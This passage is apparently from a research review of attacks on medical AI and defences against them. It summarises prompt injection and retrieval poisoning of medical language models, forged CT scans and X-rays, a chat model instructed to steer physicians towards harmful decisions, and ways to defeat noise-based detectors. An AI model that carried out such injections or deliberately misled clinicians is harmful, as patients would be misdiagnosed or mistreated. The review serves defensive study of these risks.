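Even a label-based average can hide an attack on one finding. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.60 for every abnormality and an attacker makes it miss every nodule. The F1 for nodules drops to zero, but the average falls only from 0.60 to 0.57.

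A test of a targeted attack has to check whether the targeted findings changed in the report. Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, define the threat as a report that omits a high-risk finding, such as a nodule or lesion, or describes one that does not exist. They altered both the CT scan and the text prompt that guides the report, and produced both kinds of error in two recent report generators on a public collection of chest scans. They expect omitted findings to lead to missed diagnoses and invented ones to unnecessary biopsies.

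A radiologist can check the location of an invented nodule, but a report that omits a real one gives no reason to look at that part of the scan again. The attacker must also alter the prompt as well as the scan, which limits who could carry out the attack, because the manufacturer of a finished product would often write the prompt and keep it inside the software.

### Instructions in questions and in retrieved documents

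Many medical systems search a library of guidelines, papers or past cases before answering and add what they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who cannot alter the user's question can try to mislead the model through these documents instead.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, compared the two routes with a set of 9,697 test items, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark. They tested 13 open models on text alone, including several versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral and medical models such as MedGemma and Meditron. One of the 13, Qwen-2.5-72B, also acted as judge and rated how much harm each answer, including its own, could do to a patient, from 0 to 4. Lee and colleagues report the share of answers rated 2 or more, meaning at least moderate harm, and the share rated 3 or more, meaning severe harm. These are results without any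 added defence:

| Model | Question: moderate or worse | Question: severe | Document: moderate or worse | Document: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 88.6% | 79.9% | 66.3% | 28.0% |

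A false instruction in the question led to severe harm far more often than one in a document. Attacks through documents still succeeded about two-thirds of the time by the broader measure, but many of those answers had framing or citation errors rather than a dangerous dose or bad emergency advice. The broader figure alone would therefore make the two routes look much more alike than they are. Meditron's results show that medical training did not obviously make the models safer.

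Part of the gap may come from the test itself. Lee and colleagues used medical exam items for the attacks placed in questions and research questions for the attacks placed in documents, and the research questions may give a model fewer chances to recommend something lethal. The judge also failed to return a usable rating for 27% of the attacked answers, and the researchers counted all of these as unsafe. Few of these failures can have involved Qwen-2.5-32B's answers to poisoned documents, because the total rate of severe harm there was only 1.6%. If most of the failures involved attacks in the question, they would have widened the gap.

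The defences were small models that cleaned the question or the documents first. For attacks in the question, the lowest rate of severe harm with any of these defences was 50.7%.

The benchmark puts the poisoned document directly into the model's input, so it doesn't test whether the search would have found it. Two other studies examine retrieval in systems that search with images. *Medusa* (2025) alters a scan so that its features match a false but plausible medical text, which makes the system retrieve the wrong material. Its average success rate was over 90% in report writing and diagnosis. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the attacker plants false pairs of images and reports in the library. The reports keep the usual style but understate urgency, exaggerate a normal finding or substitute a disease that looks similar. They contain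 no instructions, so a filter that searches for commands would miss them. False facts in an agent's stored memory are hard to filter for the same reason.

### Do separate tools fail independently?

Some newer systems divide the work among a tool that outlines the lesion, another that finds similar past cases, and a vision-language model that weighs the results. If the parts made mistakes independently, a disagreement between them would often warn the clinician. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this independence in a system that decides whether a photograph shows skin cancer. The retrieval tool, BiomedCLIP, finds the five most similar cases and takes a majority vote among them. A vision-language model, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-Med-7B, receives the photograph and the retrieved cases and makes the final decision.

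The researchers wrote a false diagnosis in faint text on the lesion in 344 photographs and tested the system with and without cropping. When it shrank the whole photograph before searching for similar cases, the letters ended up about 2.6 pixels high. When it cropped the photograph to the lesion first, they were about 9.1 pixels high. BiomedCLIP began to respond to the meaning of the text when the letters were 6 to 10 pixels high. The shares in the table were calculated from the published rates.

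| Result under attack | Search with the whole photograph | Search with the cropped lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 35% | 55% |
| Only one wrong | 46% | 22% |
| Both right | 19% | 23% |

With the whole photograph, the search tool was wrong in about 43% of cases and the model in about 73%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 31% of cases (0.43 × 0.73), which is close to the 35% observed. With the cropped lesion, a rough calculation gives 43% for independent errors, well below the 55% observed. So the two failed almost independently when the search tool could read the text, but failed together more often than chance would predict when it couldn't.

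Cropping did not make things worse when the researchers put the text at the edge of the photograph, because it removed the text before the search. Both components were then wrong in at most 9% of cases in either arrangement.

The components were linked by the shared photograph and by the model's use of the tool's results. When the researchers withheld the retrieved cases from the model, the share of joint errors with cropped lesions fell from 55% to 38%, so most joint errors remained.

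The extra tools slightly improved accuracy on unaltered photographs but reduced it under attack. The model alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancers and on other lesions) of 74.1% without an attack and 38.4% with one. The full system with cropping scored 77.2% and 24.7%, and its stated confidence under attack still averaged 86%. Blurring and compressing the photographs did not clearly increase confident errors compared with the model alone, which suggests that the readable false diagnosis caused the harm.

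No disagreement check could have caught the cases where both components were wrong, because with only two possible answers they must have given the same one. Among cases with at least one error, the components disagreed in 57% when the search used the whole photograph and in 29% when it used the cropped lesion. Asking for a specific diagnosis would allow two wrong components to disagree, but Paul and colleagues did not test this. A program that looked for text in the full-size photograph found 83% of the attacks, but it would not detect a perturbation without letters.

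In 309 photographs from an Argentine hospital, cropping also raised the share of cases in which both components were wrong, from 31% to 49%. Larger models might resist the text better than these two, which have about seven billion parameters each. But a stronger model would still depend on the same photograph as its tools, and adding more tools that read that photograph would not provide an independent check.

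## Can clinicians detect the manipulation, and what could it do to patients?

The signs a clinician would have to notice depend on the attack. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that experts may easily catch a faint perturbation, because the model's answer will not fit the scan they see. That works only if somebody reads the scan and trusts their own reading over the model's. If the attacker has changed the scan's content, the clinician has to realise that the scan itself is false.

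### Lung cancers added to and removed from CT scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested whether radiologists would notice false or missing lung tumours. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network fills in a blank part of an image and another, trained against it, learns to distinguish the result from a real image. They trained one GAN on tumours 10 to 16 millimetres across and a second on tiny harmless spots. To alter a scan, the program blanks a small cube of lung and fills it using one of the GANs. The GAN also receives the tissue around the cube as input, so a false tumour connects with the real anatomy next to it.

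Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had added tumours to 30 scans and removed every tumour from another 30. They made one error in total on the 20 unaltered scans. On the altered scans, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with false tumours and cleared 94% of the patients whose tumours had been erased from the scans. (The paper's detailed results give 81 of 90 readings, or 90%, for removals.) Afterwards, one radiologist mentioned some noise at the site of one removal. The other two reported nothing abnormal.

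The researchers then explained the attack to the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans. This time the three radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with false tumours (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of those with removed ones (13 of 15), based on five scans of each kind. The warning clearly helped against false tumours, but the small change for removals could be chance.

Removals were harder to spot because they leave nothing to examine. The radiologists correctly identified 2 of 30 places where a tumour had been removed and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 untouched ones. One radiologist learned to recognise a pattern in several of the false tumours, so practice may help with those.

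The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, pasting copies of real tumours into ten healthy scans without fitting them to the surrounding tissue. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake and needed about two hours for the 20 scans.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely in their diagnoses. But readers who agree on diagnoses may still differ in how well they spot fakes, and later studies found large differences in that skill. Mirsky and colleagues also trained the GANs on the same public collection that supplied the test scans. Forging a scan from an unfamiliar machine, with its own noise pattern, might be harder.

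The team tested one hospital's security, with its permission, to find out whether an intruder could reach real scans. They entered the radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small device to the CT scanner's network. The device intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the system had sent in readable form. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic. The test shows that tampering was feasible in one hospital before 2019, but not how many hospitals are exposed today.

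### Edited mammograms

Zhou and colleagues edited mammograms in a similar way, using images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained one network to make cancerous images look healthy and another to make healthy images look cancerous. They also trained a diagnostic model, which had an AUC of 0.82 on real images.

The model detected cancer in 44 of 74 cancerous images, but after editing, it classified 42 of those 44 as negative. It correctly classified 319 of 364 healthy images as negative, but after editing, it classified 209 of those 319 as positive. In total, the edits reversed 251 of 363 correct classifications, or 69%.

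Because this is content tampering, a more robust model would not necessarily have done better. When the researchers scored the model against what the edited images were meant to show, its AUC was 0.94, higher than on the real mammograms.

However, no radiologist checked whether the edited images looked healthy or cancerous, so some edits may have worked partly by exploiting quirks of the model, as a perturbation does. Mirsky and colleagues have firmer evidence on this point because radiologists made diagnoses in their study.

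Zhou and colleagues showed five breast radiologists 436 images, half of them edited, and asked only whether each was real. The radiologists then studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its edited version and the difference between the two, without further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images in the same way.

| Reader's experience | Fakes caught before training | Real images recognised before | Fakes caught after training | Real images recognised after |
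|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved after training. The reader with 13 years caught more fakes but also rejected more real images, which suggests that this reader became more suspicious rather than more skilled. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting fakes. The five readers averaged 64% correct judgements both before and after training, because one reader's gains cancelled out others' losses. Zhou and colleagues call the training promising despite this. A different kind of training would need its own test.

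Suspicion of manipulation also led radiologists to doubt real images. In an earlier session, the radiologists judged 100 images without knowing that all were real, and three of the five failed to recognise 40% to 47% of them as genuine.

The radiologists saw one reduced-size image at a time. A screening exam normally includes two views of each breast, so an attacker would have to remove a tumour from both views. A mismatch between them might reveal the edit, but the experiment did not test this.

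### X-rays of patients who do not exist

In March 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study of X-rays that AI had fabricated from scratch. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reproduces its abstract. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues recruited 17 radiologists from six countries and used 264 X-rays, half of them fake. One set mixed 77 ChatGPT-generated X-rays of various body parts with 77 real ones. The other mixed 55 chest X-rays from RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays, with 55 real ones.

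The radiologists did not know the study's purpose when they first diagnosed the images in the ChatGPT set and rated their quality. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) realised that AI-generated images were present. The other ten looked at 77 fabricated X-rays without reporting that any were artificial.

Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they classified 75% of the ChatGPT set and 70% of the RoentGen set correctly, where guessing would give 50%. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, reports that individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs.

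JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, so the fakes showed their intended diseases convincingly. Some of the radiologists may have missed the fakes because they did not expect them. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a separate study of images from another generator, where the detection rate was similar to the 75% here.

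Fake X-rays from newer generators are harder to detect, especially when the generator starts from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two recent models findings from real radiology reports and prompted them to generate matching chest X-rays. In half the attempts, the model also received a normal X-ray from another person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. Four radiologists saw the images one at a time, with the patient's age, sex and supposed diagnosis.

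They caught 56% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34% of those built on a real X-ray. Collapsed lungs were the easiest to catch, possibly because the models struggled to draw the fine line at the lung's edge. The radiologists also called 7.6% of the real images fake. That error rate sounds tolerable but would be unworkable in a hospital, where fakes are rare. If a share p of all X-rays is fake, radiologists catch a share s of the fakes and wrongly suspect a share f of the real ones, the chance that a suspected image really is fake is

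s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p))

If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, which is probably far more than the real rate, 100,000 X-rays would include 100 fakes. Radiologists with these rates would catch 34 of them and wrongly suspect about 7,600 genuine images, so fewer than one suspicion in 200 would be correct. In practice they would probably raise fewer alarms and catch fewer fakes, because 80% of the images in the experiment were synthetic, which may have made the readers more suspicious. The four radiologists also agreed little about which images were fake, so a second reader would catch some fakes that the first missed but would also add false alarms.

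Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the fakes he or she had missed, each next to a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79% of the pairs for one model and 84% for the other, with 50% expected by chance. This does not establish that a patient's prior exam would expose a forgery, because the real image came from a different patient and the readers knew that one of the two was fake. In clinical use, a prior exam would make the disease look new, as a doctor would expect in someone who had recently fallen ill. If the forger started from the patient's own normal X-ray, the ribs and heart would also match the prior exam.

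### Harmful advice about genuine evidence

An AI system can also mislead a doctor without anyone altering the scan or the record. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* with 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in anonymised cases while discussing each case with a language model.

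Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. The model had instructions to steer the physician towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful options in the adversarial condition. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the model tried to influence.

| Result | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
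|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The same physicians worked in both conditions, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the gap. But part of the gap may come from good advice in the aligned condition. The comparison does not show how often these physicians would have made harmful choices on their own, because both conditions included an AI set up to influence the outcome. If the rate without AI were 10%, for example, the adversarial model would have added 39 percentage points rather than 47.

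More experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions while using the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

The evidence here was sound, unlike in content tampering, but the conversation with the model changed how the physicians interpreted it. Someone who controlled the model's instructions could do this without access to the image archive, and proving that a scan was authentic would not prevent it. A colleague who reviewed the same case without the model might still reach the right answer, which is much less likely when the scan itself is false.

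Ordinary wrong advice can also mislead doctors, even those trained in AI literacy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The point at which clinicians see an AI's suggestion may matter more than their general awareness. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. In that study, experienced primary care physicians resisted the AI's mistakes much better than less experienced users did. This seems to conflict with the findings of Barrit and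 colleagues, but they compared specialists with one another, and their model was pursuing a harmful goal through a conversation rather than making mistakes.

A hospital could therefore ask clinicians to record their own answer before they see the model's. This should help against deliberately misleading advice from the model and against faint perturbations, because the scan still shows the patient's real condition. It would not help if someone had removed the tumour from the scan.

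### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

None of these studies measured what happened to patients. The researchers used archived scans, fabricated images or anonymised cases, and nobody received treatment because of an altered result. Letting real patients act on false diagnoses would be unethical, so the harms below are inferences from how care normally works. The table lists the likely result of each kind of error and checks that could prevent that result.

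| Error | Likely result | Checks that could stop it | How a check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan or model misses a disease | Treatment starts late | Prior exams, symptoms, a different kind of test | The patient feels well and nobody orders another test |
| The scan or model shows a disease that is not there | Needless follow-up, biopsy or surgery | A repeat scan on other equipment, laboratory results | The attacker alters the repeat scan too |
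| The model ranks an urgent patient too low | The patient loses priority | Examination by staff, a limit on waiting time | Staff rely on the ranking |
| A model argues for a harmful treatment | The patient receives the wrong care | A decision recorded before consulting the model, a second clinician | The colleague consults the same model |

A missed disease is probably the hardest error to correct, because doctors stop investigating after a clear result. Suppose someone edits a 12-millimetre lung tumour out of a yearly screening scan, and the tumour's volume doubles every 180 days (an assumed but plausible rate). By the next screening, it will have about four times the volume and be 19 millimetres across, and it may have spread. The delay could lower the chance of a cure, by an amount that depends on the cancer.

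A prior exam that showed the tumour could reveal its removal from the new scan, since a solid lump that vanishes without treatment needs an explanation. The radiologist might still accept the change, because some lumps are infections that clear up. If the tumour is new, a clean prior exam will make the false result more believable. Symptoms provide a separate check, since a doctor should not be satisfied with a clear scan when a patient is coughing blood, but people who attend screening usually have no symptoms.

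False tumours lead to more tests, each of which could reveal the error. In the CT experiment, the radiologists judged that a third of the false tumours needed immediate surgery or biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. For a needle biopsy of the lung, the team normally takes new images to guide the needle. If those images are genuine, they will show no tumour, and the team can stop before inserting the needle. If surgeons planned an operation from the old scan alone, their chance to notice the error would come later and at greater risk to the patient.

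A repeat scan is useful only if the attacker cannot alter it too. Mirsky and colleagues found that their method could make a false tumour appear to grow from one scan to the next, and growth is a strong sign of cancer. An intruder who stayed in the hospital's network could therefore make the follow-up scan appear to confirm the disease. A scan at another hospital, stored in another archive, would be a better check than another scan on the same machine. A test that produces different data, such as an ultrasound of a suspicious breast lump, would also be better.

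A false tumour could harm a patient even if it never leads to treatment. The patient may believe for months that they have cancer, and Mirsky and colleagues point out that this could be the attacker's whole aim, for instance to make a political candidate withdraw. A genuine scan later would correct the diagnosis, but the candidate would already have withdrawn.

Ranking errors harm patients by delaying their care. In tests on stored records, attacks on survival models have reversed the order of urgent and less urgent patients. In the experiment by Mirsky and colleagues, radiologists took about ten minutes per CT scan. At that pace, if an attack moves a patient with bleeding in the brain from first to last in a queue of 20 scans, a single radiologist reaches that scan about 190 minutes later. The scan and the eventual report may both be correct, in which case a review of diagnostic accuracy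 would find nothing wrong. Moving a favoured patient up the queue also delays everyone that patient overtakes, without any change to their records.

A limit on waiting time would cap the delay whatever the model recommended. In this example, requiring someone to look at every emergency scan within 30 minutes would cut the wait by 160 minutes, provided the hospital had enough staff. A nurse examining the patient could also notice drowsiness or a weak arm and ask for an immediate reading, even if an attacker had altered the scan, the record and the model. Someone using an automatic insulin pump at home would not have a nurse there to notice signs of an overdose.

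## Which changes to the model or its input checks reduce the danger?

Clinicians miss many manipulated images, so developers have also tried to protect the software. They can train the model so that perturbations affect it less, or add a program that flags or cleans suspicious inputs before the model uses them. Nearly all of these defenses are designed for evasion attacks and would do little against content tampering.

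### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training teaches a model with manipulated examples and their correct labels. Dong and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the training images. The inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, as an attacker would, usually with PGD. The outer step adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image, as in ordinary training. The updated model has new weak points, so the program searches again in the next round. With ten PGD steps per search, training takes about ten times the usual computation, according to Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*.

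In the toy model with 10,000 pixels, the attack raised a healthy patient's score from −1 to +1. If adversarial training cut the average size of the weights from 0.01 to 0.004, the same attack would raise the score only to −0.2, which is still on the healthy side. However, the model would lose whatever the larger weights had contributed to ordinary diagnosis.

The faint image patterns that attackers exploit can contribute substantially to a model's accuracy. Mouton and colleagues perturbed training images until a model assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled the images with those classes. A radiologist would see mislabelled scans, but a new model trained only on these images correctly classified 59% of ordinary tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 82% of ordinary chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing gives 50%). The patterns therefore carry information about the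 diagnosis, as Ilyas and colleagues had argued for photographs. Adversarial training makes a model rely on them less.

The table compares standard and adversarially trained models. The first two rows come from Mouton and colleagues, who allowed changes of 4/255 per pixel, and the others from Dong and colleagues, who allowed 8/255. The figures in every row but the last are accuracies.

| Images | Standard, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked |
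|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | About 0% | 57.5% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 82.9% | 72.6% | About 0% | 59.0% |
| Retinal photographs, two classes | 71.3% | 58.8% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Skin, two classes | 64.9% | 61.2% | 1.6% | 34.8% |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.117 | 0.355 |

Performance under attack improved, but the last three results are still worse than guessing. The chest X-ray model held up much better against smaller changes. For changes of 2/255, its AUC was 0.626, compared with 0.157 for the standard model.

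A model whose score drops only slightly under attack is still of little use if that score was low to begin with. A retinal model trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, scored 55.0% on clean photographs and 49.2% under the strongest attack. With only two possible answers, a model that calls almost everyone ill could produce similar scores, and an attacker could do little to lower them.

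The loss of accuracy on clean images depends on the task. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found no loss on chest X-rays but some on lung ultrasound. On mammograms, adversarial training alone raised accuracy by no more than about five percentage points under most attack strengths. They suggest that high-resolution images are already harder to attack. Outlining organs seems to be an easier case. Dong and colleagues report that a lung-outlining model's Dice score fell only from 0.988 to 0.981 on clean X-rays, while its score under attack rose from 0.246 to 0.860.

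Larger networks also benefited more from adversarial training. A large network trained this way graded 41.5% of attacked retinal photographs correctly, compared with 24.2% for a small one. Ma and colleagues had blamed the weakness of medical models partly on oversized networks. This result doesn't refute them, because both networks scored zero without the training, but it suggests that shrinking a network is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

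Adversarial training can help even when nobody is attacking. When Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images with blur, noise, compression and altered contrast, adversarial training raised accuracy on retinal cross-sections from 27.7% to 60.9%. However, their images were only 32 pixels wide, far too small for most diagnoses. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models were still sensitive to changes in contrast unless training included those changes.

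Adversarial training protects against perturbations like those used in training, up to roughly the same size. Even then, the model may be too inaccurate to be useful. The longitudinal mammogram model, for example, did only slightly better than guessing on attacked exams.

### Adding noise to expose a perturbation

Other defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect attacked images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska propose a detector that needs no extra training. It runs the model on a scan, adds faint random noise, runs the model again and compares the two predictions. The noise should barely change the prediction for a genuine scan, but they argue that on an attacked scan it disrupts the perturbation and moves the prediction back towards the true class.

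The program repeats this with eight samples of noise and takes the median change. It raises an alarm if the change exceeds

T = 2 · std(t)

where t is the list of changes that noise causes in clean images.

The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans, with four kinds of attack. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and falsely flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Detection ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, but the abstract reports only the highest figure.

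These averages leave out images the model misread before the attack and attacks that failed to change its answer. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they do no harm. In one test on all 624 chest X-rays, with both groups included, detection fell to 86.1% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 3.0%. The best noise strength ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 between models and was only 0.01 against one of the four attacks. A hospital would have to choose a setting without knowing which attack to expect.

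The paper's conclusion cites "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the detector, but the paper reports no attempt to build one. It argues that the noise is stronger than the perturbation and so destroys it.

The toy model shows the gap in that argument. Noise adds to a perturbation without removing it. The attacked image scored +1, and random noise of strength 0.03 would typically move that score by about 0.03. The wrong diagnosis would survive and the detector would see nothing unusual. Real networks are less regular than the toy, and the attacks in the study stopped as soon as the answer flipped. That leaves the image just across the boundary between two diagnoses, where a slight push can send it back. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep going until the wrong answer held up under noise, by searching for the perturbation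 that maximises

E_η[ L(θ, x + δ + η, y) ]

the average loss over many samples of noise η. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a moderate number of samples is often enough, however many random patterns the defence can produce.

Earlier defences based on randomness have failed in this way. One resized and padded each image at random, and its designers dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that such an attack cut the model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the image fooled the model ten times out of ten.

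A closer precedent is *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which also detects attacks by measuring how predictions change when noise is added. In its own tests, the detection rate fell but stayed high against an attacker who averaged over 100 noisy copies. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then broke the detector by searching for altered images whose predictions were as stable under noise as those for ordinary images, and no more confident. The same method applies to the radiology detector.

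By 2020, researchers treated adaptive testing as mandatory before publishing a defence, according to *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020). Until someone tests the radiology detector this way, its 94.8% result applies only to attackers who don't know the detector is there.

### What the alarms would mean in a hospital

Suppose a group of hospitals screens 100,000 scans a year and 10 of them are manipulated (an invented number, and probably a high one). The detector catches 95% of manipulated scans and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones:

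- true alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

About 1,000 alarms would be false and 9 or 10 would be true, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. With the radiology detector's published rates, there would be about 3,000 false alarms.

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine scan in 10,500. Existing tests are too small to demonstrate a false-alarm rate that low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 624 clean X-rays, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.5%.

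The 1,000 false alarms amount to fewer than three a day. Whether that is too many depends on what staff do with them. Each one takes a little time if the flagged scan goes to a radiologist without the model's result, but a security team that has to investigate every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously.

A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged scans, would leave about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones if the two checks made independent mistakes. But a blurred scan or unusual anatomy could easily set off both.

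### Patches, cleaning and voting

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that faint noise does little against an adversarial patch. They argue that a radiologist would easily see a patch on a scan, but this helps only if a radiologist looks at the scan.

A better approach is to classify many partial views of the image and let them vote. Take an image 224 pixels wide and 224 overlapping vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide. A patch 22 pixels wide, about 1% of the image, can touch at most

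22 + 19 − 1 = 40 strips

At worst, all 40 votes switch from the leading diagnosis to its rival, which shrinks the lead by 80. If the lead exceeds 80, no patch of this size can change the result, wherever it is. Four patches in different places could touch 160 strips and shrink the lead by 320. The proof no longer works in that case, because there are only 224 votes and the lead can't be larger than that.

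Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, add a filter before the vote. It replaces each pixel with a value close to those of its neighbours, in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, to smooth out the sharp patterns that make a patch effective. They tested it on everyday photographs from ImageNet, with patches in the corners:

| Patches | Filtered-ViT, attacked | Smoothed-ViT, attacked | Filtered-ViT, clean |
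|---|---|---|---|
| One, covering 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% | 85.1% |
| Four, covering 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% | 79.8% |
| One, covering 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 67.5% |

Smoothed-ViT, an earlier system, votes on partial views without the filter. The filter helped most against several small patches and hardly at all against a single large one. This makes sense because a 7-pixel window in the middle of a large patch contains only pixels from the patch.

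Clean accuracy varies by almost 18 percentage points, which is puzzling because accuracy on images without patches should not depend on the patches used elsewhere. The paper also describes no attack that takes the filter into account. The filter can use a map of the model's attention, and a patch might alter that map across the whole image, so the simple vote-counting proof may not hold for the complete system.

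The medical evidence for Filtered-ViT concerns natural artefacts, not attacks. An ordinary vision transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. For an MRI artefact that resembled small brain bleeds, the error rate fell from 85% to 58%. Khanal and colleagues show one image of each kind, so these results only illustrate what the filter might do in a hospital.

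Purification is meant to clean the whole image before it reaches the model. A common version adds noise to mask the perturbation, then rebuilds the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that the noise also damages normal pixels and can itself cause wrong answers. The problem is worse in medicine because, as Dong and colleagues note, the evidence for a diagnosis may occupy only a few pixels. A network that rebuilds a mammogram could erase a speck of calcium, much as networks that reconstruct MRI scans sometimes add false anatomy or remove real anatomy.

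Some direct figures come from outside medicine. *BiRQA* (2026) tested a model that judges image quality by choosing between two pictures:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 37.6% |
| Diffusion purification | 74.1% | 45.2% |
| Adversarial training | 78.2% | 58.0% |

Purification reduced accuracy on clean images by more and still left the model below the 50% expected from guessing. It did slightly better than adversarial training against one attack that doesn't use gradients. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that existing methods are slow and work poorly against alterations with no pixel limit. Weak testing is a problem here too. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises one improved purifier because its designers tested it only against the attack that had broken its predecessor.

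Dong and colleagues describe MedRDF, a medical system that makes several noisy copies of a scan, cleans each one and takes the majority diagnosis. It also gives the doctor a score for how far to trust that diagnosis.

An ensemble combines the predictions of several different models. Dong and colleagues describe a lung-nodule system that averages the probabilities from adversarially trained networks with different designs. Majority voting helps only if most of the models resist the attack. If an attack independently fools each of three models 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 22% of the time, but if the rate for each model is 70%, the majority is wrong 78% of the time. Bortsova and colleagues' retinal tests also suggest that models with the same public pretraining tend to fail together. An attacker who has all the models can compute a perturbation against their average.

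### What a certificate guarantees

A new attack could defeat any of the defences that rest on tests alone. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. The usual method for perturbations is randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of a scan and returns the most common answer. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) states the guarantee precisely. The answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 distance below

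R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise. The model gives its most common answer on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies and its second most common answer on at most a share p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

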